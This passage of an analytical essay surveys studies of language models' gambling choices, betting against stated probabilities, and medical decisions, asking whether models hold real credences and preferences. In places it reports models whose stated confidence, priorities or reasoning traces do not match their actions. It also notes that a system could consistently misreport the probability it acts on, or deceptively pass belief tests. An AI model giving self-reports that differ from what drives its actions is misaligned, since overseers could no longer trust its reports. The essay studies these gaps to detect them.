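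Wang and colleagues explain the behaviour with a delta rule that updates the value of the chosen planet, and a second rule that turns the difference between the two planets' values into a probability of choosing each. The fitted learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.33, within the range in the table above. But this isn't good evidence that the language models use a delta rule, because Wang and colleagues didn't fit any alternatives, including Bayesian ones.

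The fitted learning model also predicts far more switching than the language models showed. One parameter sets how reliably the learner picks the planet with the higher value, and in nearly every condition it reached 5, the maximum Wang and colleagues allowed. If gold counts as 1, a learner that always visits X will value X at about 0.25 and Y at 0. With the parameter at 5, it should choose X with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−5 × 0.25)), or 0.78, and so visit Y on about one trial in five. A habit of repeating the last choice would fit better, and Wang and colleagues suggest adding one to the learning model.

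In the other condition, X had a 75% chance of gold and Y had 25%. At temperature 0, the models chose X on 95% to 98% of trials. This does not establish that they were sensitive to the odds, because they also chose X first almost every time in both conditions, and a system that always answered "X" and ignored the gold would have scored 100%. Giving Planet Y the better odds in half of the runs would show how much the preference for X depends on what the models learned about the gold.

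## What do language models' choices between gambles with stated odds show?

When a prompt states the odds of a gamble, the model does not need to estimate them. Its choices can show whether it uses those odds and how it trades average payoff against risk. But as the second section explained, they can reveal at most a utility function.

These experiments still help explain why a model might turn down a gamble whose payoffs vary widely. It may have a stable attitude to risk, or it may just be calculating averages or writing what people usually write about gambling.

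### From coin bets to expected value

In a 2023 article for The Conversation, Mayank Kejriwal described bets that he and his student Zhisheng Tang had put to models like BERT, an early language model from Google. In one bet, heads wins a diamond and tails loses a car. Asked to pick a side, the models picked tails about half the time. They did much better after a small set of example questions and answers, but their performance dropped by over 25% when the bets involved cards or dice instead of coins. The examples seem to have taught them more about coin questions than about gambles in general. Kejriwal reported that ChatGPT, a much larger model, still hadn't solved decisions of this kind.

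Even small models can now do far better. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered open models a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with a stated chance of winning between 30% and 70%. The gamble's average payoff ranged from 15% below the sure sum to 15% above it. When allowed to write out its reasoning first, Qwen3-4B, a model with only 4 billion parameters, switched to the gamble almost exactly where the average payoff overtook the sure sum. Models that answered without reasoning often responded only weakly to the difference in payoff.

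This sharp switch rules out even moderate caution. The square-root agent from the second section values a chance p of a prize at p² times the prize, which is p times the gamble's average payoff. In this experiment, p was at most 0.7 and the average payoff was at most 1.15 times the sure sum. The agent would value every gamble at no more than about 0.8 times the sure sum (0.7 × 1.15), so it would never gamble. Qwen's choices fit a utility function equal to dollars, with the stated probabilities taken at face value, but a spreadsheet that only compared average payoffs would make the same choices.

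### How much to stake

In the Cambridge Gambling Task, a standard psychological test, a player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, one of which hides a coin. She guesses the colour of that box and chooses what share of her points to bet on her guess. The split between the colours ranges from 6:4 to 9:1. If a correct bet wins the amount staked and a wrong one loses it, each point bet on the more common colour gains 2p − 1 points on average, where p is that colour's share of the boxes. This is 0.2 points at 6:4 and 0.8 at 9:1.

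An agent whose utility equals its points should stake as much as it can at every split. If p is the probability of winning, an agent whose utility is the logarithm of its points should stake a fraction 2p − 1 of them, which is 20% at 6:4 and 80% at 9:1. The two agents agree on the odds and bet differently only because their utilities differ.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave this task to 120 people and to five models that have since been superseded. The models almost always chose the commoner colour, even at 6:4, where people often didn't. People staked about a quarter of their points at 6:4 and much more as the odds improved, while the models' stakes varied less:

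| Player | Typical stake | Total score compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 | About 90% at every split | Higher |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 60% | Higher |
| GPT-4o | Mostly below 50% | About the same |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mostly below 30%, rising at the best odds | Lower |

Li, Zhang and colleagues describe the models' betting as rigid, but o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 needed high, steady stakes to maximise their average points. Their bet sizes barely changed with the odds, and they earned the highest scores. GPT-4o's moderate stakes are harder to explain. A cautious maximiser of expected utility who stakes less than the limit should normally stake more when the odds improve, so a habit of betting a middling amount seems a better explanation than caution.

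The researchers also fitted a psychological model to the choices and concluded that all five language models exaggerate probabilities, treating likely events as even more likely. But the language models may have judged the odds correctly. Always choosing the more common colour is the best policy when the odds are 6:4, and choosing it almost every time could have produced the same estimate.

### Three gambles with the same average loss

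Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, tested attitudes to variance more directly. Each of six models started with $100 and played for up to 100 rounds. In every round it could leave with its money or choose one of three gambles, all of which lose money on average. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B saw these options:

| Option | Payout per $1 staked | Mean | Variance | Balance if a $10 stake wins |
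|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning | $9.00 | 0.9 | 7.29 | $180 |
| 25% chance of winning | $3.60 | 0.9 | 2.43 | $126 |
| 50% chance of winning | $1.80 | 0.9 | 0.81 | $108 |
| Leave | $1.00 | 1.0 | 0 | $100 |

For the other four models, only the gambles with the highest and lowest variance had the same average loss.

Because the gambles have the same mean payoff, a difference in expected payoff can't explain a model's preference among them. But as with coins A and B in the first section, the gamble that wins most often also has the lowest variance, so a model may favour it for either reason. The choices don't show which, because the menu has no gamble like coin C, which pays something even when it loses.

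An agent can also leave. Every way of playing on loses money on average, so an agent whose utility equals its dollars should leave at once, and so should a more cautious one. If one round is left and each extra dollar adds more utility than the last, the 10% gamble is the best of the three. So neither simple caution nor a simple taste for risk would lead an agent to pick the 50% gamble in that round.

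Lee and colleagues used four versions of the prompt: a basic one, one that asked the model to maximise its reward, one that asked it to set its own target, and one that asked it to do both. The table compares the two versions that asked for a target with the two that didn't.

| Model | Highest-variance choices, no target | Highest-variance choices, target | Bankrupt, no target | Bankrupt, target |
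|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.1% | 93.3% | 51.4% | 67.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.6% | 64.2% | 16.1% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.8% | 51.4% | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 28.3% | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.6% | 4.8% | 21.4% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.9% | 0.4% | 10.6% | 10.9% |

Without a target, the models as a group favoured the gamble with the lowest variance, but Gemini's and Claude's choices differed greatly. Asking for a target raised the overall bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. Asking for the highest reward did not clearly change the rate, although a model that took this to mean maximising its average winnings would have left in the first round.

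A target changes which gamble is sensible. Suppose one round is left and a player with $100 can stake $10. If she only needs to finish with at least $105, the 50% gamble is her best chance. If she needs $150, only the 10% gamble can get her there. Like the hungry juncos in the third section, she then accepts more variance because a safer choice can't reach the threshold. The prompt may therefore have changed the models' goal without changing their attitude to variance.

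### Could order or wording explain the choices?

The menu listed leaving first and the highest-variance gamble last for the GPT, Gemini and Claude models, and used the reverse order for Llama and Gemma. The gamble Gemini chose most often was always last on its list, so its 88% could partly reflect a tendency to pick the last option. Order alone can't explain why a target changed the choices, because the menu was the same with or without one.

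The GPT figures may also be distorted, because many GPT replies reached their length limit before announcing a decision, and the scoring software then recorded the last option mentioned. A reply that was working through the menu in order would often have ended on the highest-variance gamble. Among GPT replies that did announce a decision, 5.5% chose that gamble with the basic prompt and 19.6% with a target. The share still rises with a target, but the table's percentages for the two GPT models are probably much too high.

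The wording of a prompt affects how models gamble. In a related experiment, Lee and colleagues simulated a slot machine that pays out three times the stake 30% of the time. They added up to five elements to the prompt, such as a request to set a target or a hint about hidden patterns. When four of the models could choose their own stakes, they went bankrupt in 11.5% of games with none of these elements and in 59.0% of games with all five.

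Among prompts with the same number of elements, those that stated both the chance of winning and the payout had bankruptcy rates only 5 to 8 percentage points lower than those that didn't. Telling the models explicitly that the game loses money on average, and that stopping at once is best, had a larger effect. In games where the models could choose stakes of up to $70, it cut Gemini's bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% and Llama's from 82% to 47%. Llama's choices, at least, can't be explained entirely by a stable preference over the stated payoffs, since the payoffs were the same with and without this statement.

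### Testing the axioms

Instead of interpreting particular choices, Tak and colleagues tested four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions directly:

- For completeness, they asked each question twice with the options swapped, and the model had to choose the same option both times.
- For transitivity, they asked for every comparison among three options and looked for cycles.
- For continuity, they offered a sure $20 against a gamble between $30 and $10, raising the chance of $30 in steps of 5 points. The model had to switch to the gamble once and not switch back.
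- For independence, they checked whether a preference survived when each option came with the same chance of a third outcome.

The independence test can detect the second section's rule, which scores a gamble by its mean minus 0.3 times its variance. In one question, the model chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The rule ranks a certain $30 above a certain $20, but it scores the first gamble at 23.4 − 26.5 = −3.1 and the second at 16.7 − 6.6 = 10.1. This reverses the ranking, so the rule fails the test.

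Models that wrote out their reasoning satisfied the axioms more consistently than models that didn't, so reasoning seems to make choices more coherent. But this is weak evidence that the models have preferences of their own, because the continuity and independence prompts included an instruction to maximise monetary gain as well as the odds. A model could pass the continuity test by calculating averages and answer the independence question above by noticing that $30 is more than $20.

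Studies can also use the same axiom's name for quite different measurements. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures completeness by the probability that a model's answer is one of the options offered. A model that always answered "A" would get a perfect score on this measure but completely fail the test with swapped options.

Newer models are still sometimes inconsistent in other kinds of choice. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on moral dilemmas at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, giving 12 sets of choices for each model. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, but its choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles in only 10 of the 12 sets.

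Tak and colleagues also found that the same Qwen model that compared gambles so accurately was inconsistent when pricing everyday objects. On average, it would pay up to $7.89 for an object such as a mug but sell it for as little as $5.17. A trader could repeatedly buy the mug from the model and sell it back at a profit, so if the model has a stable preference for money, these prices don't reflect it.

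In another of their experiments, models chose between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with an unknown mix. They won if they drew a red ball. Most models nearly always chose the known urn. Tak and colleagues interpret this as ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds. But a credence of 0.49 in drawing red from the unknown urn would produce the same choice. The experiment would also need bets on black to rule this out, as with Ellsberg's urn in the second section.

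### Measuring the distance from rational choice

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes three continuous measures of how serious a model's violations are, which a count of them doesn't show. Each measure is designed to be zero when some coherent objective or set of probabilities fits all of the model's answers.

The simplest measure applies to stated probabilities. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.8 and tails 0.4, and a ticket on either side pays 1 if it wins. At those prices, a bettor can sell the model half a ticket on each side for 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. She pays out 0.5 whichever side wins, so she always keeps 0.1. A set of bets that guarantees one party a loss is called a Dutch book, and the measure is the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked, here 0.1.

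The other two measures use spending decisions. Suppose a model has 10 points to spend in each round on tickets that pay 5 points if their side comes up:

| Round | Price of a heads ticket | Price of a tails ticket | Heads tickets bought | Tails tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

In round 1, the model could have bought its round 2 tickets for 8 points, so it seems to prefer the tickets it bought in round 1. In round 2, it could have bought its round 1 tickets for 8 points, which suggests the opposite preference. No utility function that rises with the number of tickets fits both choices.

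One spending measure is based on how far we must shrink the budgets in these comparisons to remove the contradiction. We must shrink them to 8 points, 80% of their original size, so the score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The other measure tests whether a single set of credences and a single utility function can together fit the choices, and it shrinks the larger payoff in each comparison instead of the budget. That payoff must shrink from 20 points to 10, so the score is 0.5. Because the same choices get different scores, we can't compare scores across the two measures.

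Andrews knew of no study that had applied the joint test of credences and utilities to a language model. The test assumes that utility never rises faster than payoff, so a consistent risk-taker could fail it.

A model can pass, however, without using the stated odds. If it always spent half its budget on each side, it would score zero on both spending measures, because its choices fit a credence of 0.5 in heads and a logarithmic utility function. It would score zero even if the prompt stated that heads had a probability of 0.8. Andrews cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5's budget choices came within 0.3% of full consistency on average, better than people in similar experiments. That consistency doesn't show that the model used the stated odds.

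More generally, coherence doesn't show which objective a system is pursuing, as Andrews emphasises. An agent that wanted to lose as much money as possible could satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and it would always take tails in Kejriwal and Tang's bet. Several utility functions can also fit the same finite set of choices, so even a perfect score doesn't determine how the system would choose between new gambles. And a model can satisfy the axioms whether its objective is its own or came from the prompt.

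### Preference, calculation or imitation?

The best evidence for stable preferences is that the models differ from one another consistently. In the experiment with three losing gambles, ranking the six models by how often they chose the highest-variance gamble gives the same order with and without a target. This is only modest support, because the order of the options was never varied for any model and the GPT figures are unreliable.

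Calculation explains the accurate choices at least as well, especially since they usually depend on written reasoning. But a model that calculates could still have a preference, because a person who wants money would also work out the averages. In one reasoning trace printed by Tak and colleagues, a model choosing between $20 and $30 wrote that it had no preferences and couldn't receive money. It then wrote about which answer the user expected and settled on "Indifferent", but answered $30. This doesn't look much like consulting a preference, though the mismatch between the reasoning and the answer also shows that such traces don't reliably reveal what produces the answer.

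Imitation better explains why wording so easily changes a model's apparent attitude to risk. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act frightened, it almost stopped gambling, and when they told it to act angry, it took gambles that were worse than the sure sum. The curve they fitted to its "frightened" choices gave little weight even to high probabilities. The prompt still stated the odds, so it would be odd to call this a change in credence. In Lee and colleagues' slot machine, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that three losses suggested "a potential cold streak", although the prompt had stated a fixed 30% chance of winning. Gamblers often write such things, but an agent that accepted the stated odds would have no reason to.

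Calculation seems to be the better explanation of the accurate choices, and imitation seems to be the better explanation of many of the shifts. More tests of whether models maximise average winnings won't settle this, because an agent that wants money and a system that only calculates the average should give the same answers. Consistent departures from the average would be more informative, for example if a model given no instruction about its goal treated a 50% chance of 100 points as worth 40. If a utility function fitted to such answers also predicted the model's choices among new gambles, including ones like coin C, and still did so when the order, wording and currency changed, that would be evidence that the model has a real preference about risk.

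If a model makes more mistakes when the same odds appear as "17 in 34" instead of 50%, and the mistakes disappear when it has a calculator, that would suggest it is calculating. To test for imitation, an experimenter could describe one losing gamble as a lottery ticket, an insurance policy and a research grant, with the same odds and payoffs each time. People buy lottery tickets and insurance even though both lose money on average. A model that copied them would accept or refuse the gamble depending on the description, whereas one with a stable preference over the payoffs would treat all three alike.

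## How can a test tell a credence from a response to observed frequencies?

A system that bets on the coin with the better record might have a credence about the coin, a running average of its winnings, or a habit left over from training. All three produce the same bets as long as the task stays the same. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the task so that a system with credences would choose differently from a system with only a running average or a habit.

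### Four changes to a coin task

Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between flipping a blue coin and a red coin, earning 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. After 100 flips of each, blue has landed heads 80 times and red 50 times, and the system nearly always chooses blue. A system with credences would do this because it is more confident of heads on blue and wants points. A delta-rule learner would do it because it has averaged about 8 points from blue and 5 from red. A system with a fixed policy would do it because training gave it the rule "choose blue".

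The experimenter now makes one change and looks at the system's first choice afterwards, before new winnings can teach it anything.

One test is to swap the prizes so that both coins pay on tails. With a uniform prior, the credence-holder's credence in tails is 0.21 for blue and 0.5 for red, so it switches to red at once. The learner still has higher average winnings for blue. With a learning rate of 0.1, it needs about seven rounds of poor winnings before that average drops below 5.

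One test is to show the system flips that carry no reward. The experimenter flips the blue coin another 100 times while nobody is betting, and it lands heads only 10 times. If the credence-holder pools all 200 flips, its credence in heads on blue falls to 0.45, and if it suspects that the coin has changed, its credence falls further. Either way, it switches to red. The learner hasn't won or lost anything on these flips, so its averages stay the same.

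One test is to tell the system that the blue coin has been replaced with one that lands heads 20% of the time. A system with credences will switch to red if it understands and believes the message. A system that only responds to observed frequencies cannot use the message.

One test is to offer the system a new kind of bet, a ticket that pays 10 points if the next two flips of a coin both land tails, and let it choose the coin. The credence-holder values the ticket at about 2.5 points on red and 0.4 on blue, so it chooses red. The learner has no average for tickets like this. If it falls back on its averages for the coins, it chooses blue.

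| Change | Credence-holder | Delta-rule learner | Fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coins pay on tails | Red at once | Blue for about seven rounds, then red | Blue |
| 100 unpaid flips of blue, 10 of them heads | Red | Blue | Blue |
| Message that the new blue coin lands heads 20% of the time | Red | Blue until its average drops | Blue |
| Ticket on two tails in a row | Red | Blue or a guess | Blue or a guess |

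Red is the right answer in every row, so a system that switched whenever anything unusual happened would also pass. The experimenter therefore also needs matching changes that would not make a system with credences switch from blue, such as unpaid flips that mostly land heads, a message that someone has replaced the red coin with a worse one, and a ticket on two heads in a row. The unpaid heads would also detect a learner that records every unpaid flip as a win of 0, because its average for blue would fall however the coin landed.

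A failed test is harder to interpret, because a pigeon might have credences and still ignore a written message. For animals and simple networks, the experimenter could first use other coins to teach the system that a light shows which side wins the prize, and then use the light to signal the prize swap.

These tests wouldn't rule out every delta rule. If a learner averaged the outcomes themselves, and a designer added a routine that multiplies this average by the current prizes, the system would pass the tests with the prize swap, the unpaid flips and the new ticket. But as the third section explained, an average of outcomes that guides many decisions is much closer to a credence than average winnings are.

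### What is one more flip worth?

An average of past outcomes doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Suppose one coin has landed heads 2 times in 4 flips and another 200 times in 400. The system can call heads or tails on the next flip of either coin, and a correct call pays 1. Under a uniform prior, the probability of winning is 0.5 with either coin, so the payoff has the same mean (0.5) and variance (0.25). A system that responds only to frequency, mean and variance has no reason to treat the coins differently.

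Now let the system see one extra flip before it calls. If the first coin lands heads, the probability of heads on the following flip rises to 4/7, and if it lands tails, the probability of tails rises to 4/7. The credence-holder can call whichever side just came up and win with probability 0.571 instead of 0.5, so the extra flip is worth 0.071. For the second coin, the probability rises only to 202/403, and the extra flip is worth about 0.001. In general, after n flips split evenly between heads and tails,

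value of one extra flip = 1 / (2(n + 3)).

An agent with credences that cares only about its average winnings should pay 0.02 to see another flip of the first coin but not of the second. A system that uses a single delta rule and has an estimate of 0.5 for each coin can't distinguish the coins this way. With a learning rate of 0.1, the next flip of either coin would move its estimate for that coin to 0.45 or 0.55, so even if the system could calculate the value of a flip, it would get 0.05 for both coins.

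To avoid having to interpret prices, the experimenter could give the system a bet on each coin and let it see one more flip of either coin for free before betting. The credence-holder would choose the coin that has landed heads 2 times in 4 flips. But so would a system with a bonus for rarely tried options, like the one Haupt and Narayanan added to their algorithm. Adding a third coin that has landed heads 4 times in 4 flips would distinguish the two systems. The credence-holder thinks this coin has a 5/6 probability of landing heads, and even if the next flip landed tails, the probability would still be 5/7. It would bet on heads either way, so it has no reason to see another flip. The bonus would favour this coin as much as the one with 2 heads, because both have been flipped four times.

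*Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes a related test that psychologists use, called the Horizon Task. A player is told which of two slot machines to use for her first four plays. In one condition, she plays one machine once and the other three times. She then gets either one free choice or six. If she gets only one, she can't use anything she learns from it, but if she gets six, a good result from the less familiar machine can improve the next five choices. Someone who values information for its use should therefore pick the less familiar machine more often when six choices remain.

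*CogBench* (2024) includes this task in a set of psychological tests for language models. When *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) tried it on GPT-3, the model strongly favoured the machine it had seen more often, the opposite of what a search for information would produce. GPT-3 is a very old model, so its result is weak evidence about current models. Comparing behaviour with one choice and with six is still a good test, because a simple liking for unfamiliar options would be the same in both cases.

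### Could a designer train a policy to pass?

One could object that a designer who knew about these tests could train a system on prize swaps, replaced coins and extra flips until it passed, and that the system would then have learned more habits without acquiring credences.

A system could pass any fixed set of tests by storing the answers, so the experimenter should write new tests after training ends. These might combine a prize swap with a replaced coin, or ask for a bet on exactly three heads in five flips. Storing every answer soon becomes impractical. With records of up to 100 flips per coin, there are 5,151 possible combinations of heads and tails for one coin and about 26.5 million for two, even if the prizes stay fixed. A system that does well on untrained variants almost certainly computes its answers from something more general. The obvious candidate is an estimate of each coin's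 chance of heads, kept separate from the prizes.

Training alone is no reason to deny that a system has credences. People also learn to bet well, and we still think they have opinions about coins. Whether a trained system has credences depends on whether training produced a list of answers or a state that the system can use in new situations.

Untrained variants are harder to find for language models, because their training text contains many probability problems. A model might also pass by writing out the calculation, which is a good explanation of accurate choices at stated odds (see the previous section). Unfamiliar wording helps only a little. A better approach is to leave the probability out of the prompt, so that the model has to supply it, and then check whether the same number fits both the model's reports and its behaviour.

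### Changing the payoffs for language models

The prize swap has a close counterpart in question answering. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and declining to answer scores 0. A model that maximises its average points should answer only if its credence that it is right is above L / (L + 1). This threshold is 0.5 when L is 1 and 0.9 when L is 9, so raising the penalty should make the model decline more often on the same questions.

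*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models mostly kept answering even when the penalties for wrong answers were high, although their stated confidence was informative about whether they were right. They would have scored much better by following a simple rule based on that confidence. This looks more like a fixed policy of answering than a decision based on a credence.

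Smolin and Wilder got better results from stronger models. They described the same payoffs in three ways. For example, they told a model to act if the probability was above 20%, said that missing a true case was four times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that gains 4 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. Anyone who minimises average losses should act above 20% in all three cases. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting when the request described a bet. In the strongest models, these differences largely disappeared, and the probabilities at which they started to act were closest to the instructed ones.

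Smolin and Wilder also tested whether their statistical model could predict answers to a kind of request it had not been fitted to. They fitted it to decisions under two of the three descriptions and predicted decisions under the third, then did the same with the three subject areas. For the most capable language models, the predictions still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. The requests may not have been new to the language models themselves. Even so, a separate habit for each wording would be unlikely to produce this result.

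### Betting against a stated probability

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared stated confidence with bets more directly in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (earlier titled *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*). They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, all of which now have stronger successors.

The first test used a fair coin to check that the models could do the task. A market priced heads as if its probability were 0.25, and the model had $100 to bet. Someone who wants the highest average winnings should put all $100 on heads, and someone with logarithmic utility should bet about $33. GPT-4o and both Gemini models got every version exactly right. Every model except Gemma 2 9B at least chose the right side each time.

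The main experiment used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Pal and colleagues asked each model for its confidence, and separately showed it the market's probability and asked for a bet. No model bet on the side favoured by its own stated confidence in more than 79% of cases, and strong models such as the GPT series often bet on the other side in a majority of cases. Assuming logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet for their stated confidence than a bet of zero would have been.

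A model could bet in line with its credence within each conversation and still look inconsistent across conversations. The betting prompt told the models to form their own estimate first, and this estimate could differ from the one they had given in another conversation. Smolin and Wilder found that such differences can be large. They had two models write several separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which passage came before.

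However, Pal and colleagues also found a correlation of about 90% between the sides a model chose under the two utility functions. If fresh estimates varied enough to explain the mismatch with stated confidence, the two sets of bets should have differed too. The bets seem to depend on something stable that the stated confidence doesn't capture. This could be a different credence or a habit, such as buying whichever side is cheaper.

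Pal and colleagues also ran what amounts to a value-of-information test. They asked models trivia questions and offered a search tool that would reliably give the correct answer, which the models were to use only if they were unsure. Models generally searched more often when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and for Llama and Mistral it was close to zero on one measure of confidence. How well a model was calibrated, meaning how closely its stated confidence matched the share of its answers that were correct, did little to predict how consistently it acted on its confidence.

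Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, reports a more favourable result. Three models bet an invented currency on whether other models would answer maths and logic questions correctly. Their bets of at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, and those under 1,000 coins about 74% of the time. This doesn't contradict Pal and colleagues, because Todasco compared the stakes with the right answers, not with confidence the models had reported separately. A model could stake more on questions that look easy without using its stated confidence.

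### Does the stated probability contain everything the decision uses?

Pal and colleagues had to assume a utility function to determine which bet was best. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared a model's reported probabilities with its decisions without assuming one. They gave the model a description of a patient and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, so that the reported number couldn't influence the decision, they gave it the same description and asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out, or defer.

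The conditional-independence test checks whether the decision contains information about the patient that the reported probability leaves out. Suppose a model reports a 30% probability of disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have the disease, so the reports look accurate. Suppose also that the model diagnoses the disease in 40 of these patients, of whom 24 have it, and diagnoses its absence in the other 60, of whom 6 have it. If 30% were the model's whole opinion about each patient, the rates of disease in the two groups should differ only by chance. They are 60% and 10%, so the decisions reflect information about the disease that the reported 30% leaves out.

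The monotonicity test checks whether the model shifts towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill as the reported probability of illness rises. Yamin and colleagues sorted the reports into five groups from lowest to highest and checked whether there was at least one way of valuing the three actions that made the choices shift in this direction from each group to the next.

An agent that chooses partly at random, is averse to risk or has unusual values should still pass these tests if the number it reports is its credence. But the tests require its values to depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. If those values could also depend on the patient's description, any pattern of diagnoses would fit an agent that had no opinion about the disease and simply liked giving certain diagnoses to patients with certain descriptions. This is the trade-off between credence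 and utility from the second section, and Yamin and colleagues settle it by counting whatever predicts the disease as part of the belief.

They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The tasks covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and colic in crying infants, with 200 cases each and five repetitions. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the conditional-independence test, but many of the failures were mild. The table shows how much adding the model's decision to its reported probability reduced the error in predicting the disease. A value of zero or below means the decision didn't help.

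| Model | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% | 15.2% |

The improvement was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 cases. All four models, not just the weakest, did badly on heart disease.

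The models did better on monotonicity. Nine combinations passed clearly, and six showed no violation but did not shift clearly at every step. Only Llama on fever clearly failed. On colic, Llama's decisions shifted strongly with its reported probability, even though that probability left out much of the information the decisions used. A reported probability can therefore guide a decision without reflecting everything that influences it.

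Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' reported probabilities obeyed the rules of probability. For example, a patient's chance of heart disease should equal the average of the chances with and without some further symptom, weighted by how likely the symptom is. The models usually broke this rule by more than an ordinary statistical predictor did, and none was consistently the best. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't always do well on this one, which fits the earlier point that credences can be incoherent.

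### Why passing can't prove belief

Yamin and colleagues prove that their two tests are as strong as tests of this kind can be. A system passes both if and only if some roughly rational agent whose credence is the reported number would produce exactly the same reports and decisions. But matching such an agent doesn't show that the system is one. Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as "closer to failing to falsify the belief report than to proving" it.

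A system can pass both tests while consistently misreporting the number it acts on. Suppose it reports the square of that number, so that it reports 0.64 when it acts on 0.8. The report contains all of the original information, because anyone can take the square root, and it rises when the original number rises. But if the system diagnoses the disease whenever its own number is above 0.5, an observer will see it do so whenever the report is above 0.25, and will conclude that it gives more weight to avoiding missed cases than it does. Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

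A spreadsheet that calculates a risk score, prints it and recommends a diagnosis above some cut-off would also pass. Passing shows that the report and the decision depend on the same information about the patient, but not what kind of state carries that information. Wilder, one of the researchers, similarly argues in the essay *do llms have beliefs* that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. Wilder still thinks it is useful to describe language models as having beliefs in tasks like these, because the strongest models come close to passing.

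Failing such a test shows that the number a system reports isn't the credence behind its decision, but the system might still have a different credence that it reports badly. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed conditions for belief, one of which is that a belief must be put to use. Yamin and colleagues present their tests as a way of applying that condition.

### Separating credences from preferences

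If a model's reported probabilities are roughly the ones it acts on, its decisions should reveal its preferences too. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, tried to recover these preferences in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, using the same four models and medical tasks. They looked for the costs of a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral that best explained each model's decisions. If p is the model's reported probability of disease, the expected costs are

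diagnose disease: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

diagnose no disease: p × cost of a missed case

defer: cost of deferring.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a false positive, 3 for a missed disease and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of disease is p = 0.3, diagnosing disease has an expected loss of 0.7, diagnosing its absence 0.9 and deferring 0.5, so the model should defer. The researchers counted how often each model's decision had the lowest expected loss.

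| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions | Inferred costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The models' descriptions of their own priorities matched their behaviour poorly. The inferred penalties matched it much better, but the figures in the middle column are less impressive than they look because in some tasks the models deferred almost every time. A policy of always deferring would score 100%, since it fits an agent that attaches no penalty to deferring.

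For the last column, the researchers took the probability that a model had reported in one conversation and added it to the prompt in another. If the model had already been acting on that probability, reading it should have made little difference. Instead, the models became more decisive, and the inferred cost of deferring rose.

One explanation is that the reported number played little part in the original decisions and began to guide them only once it was in the text. Another is that the models treated the number as a second opinion, since they had no information about where it came from. A doctor who privately puts a risk at 30% might similarly defer, then stop deferring when a reliable test also gives 30%, because she is less worried that her figure is wrong. The experimenter could test this second explanation by labelling the number as the model's own earlier guess, which should give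 it no extra authority.

The researchers also tried to change credences and preferences one at a time. When they told a model which costs to use, changing only the costs in their calculation predicted the improvement in its decisions moderately well (a correlation of 0.56). When they gave it the correct probabilities, changing only the probabilities in the calculation predicted the improvement badly (−0.26). Letting the inferred costs change too made the prediction much better (0.75), but this result is partly circular, because they estimated the new costs from the same decisions they were predicting. The −0.26 result still counts against the view that these models combine a separate credence with stable preferences, because on that view the correct probabilities should have changed only the credence.

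## Is Bayesian-looking behaviour evidence of Bayesian computation?

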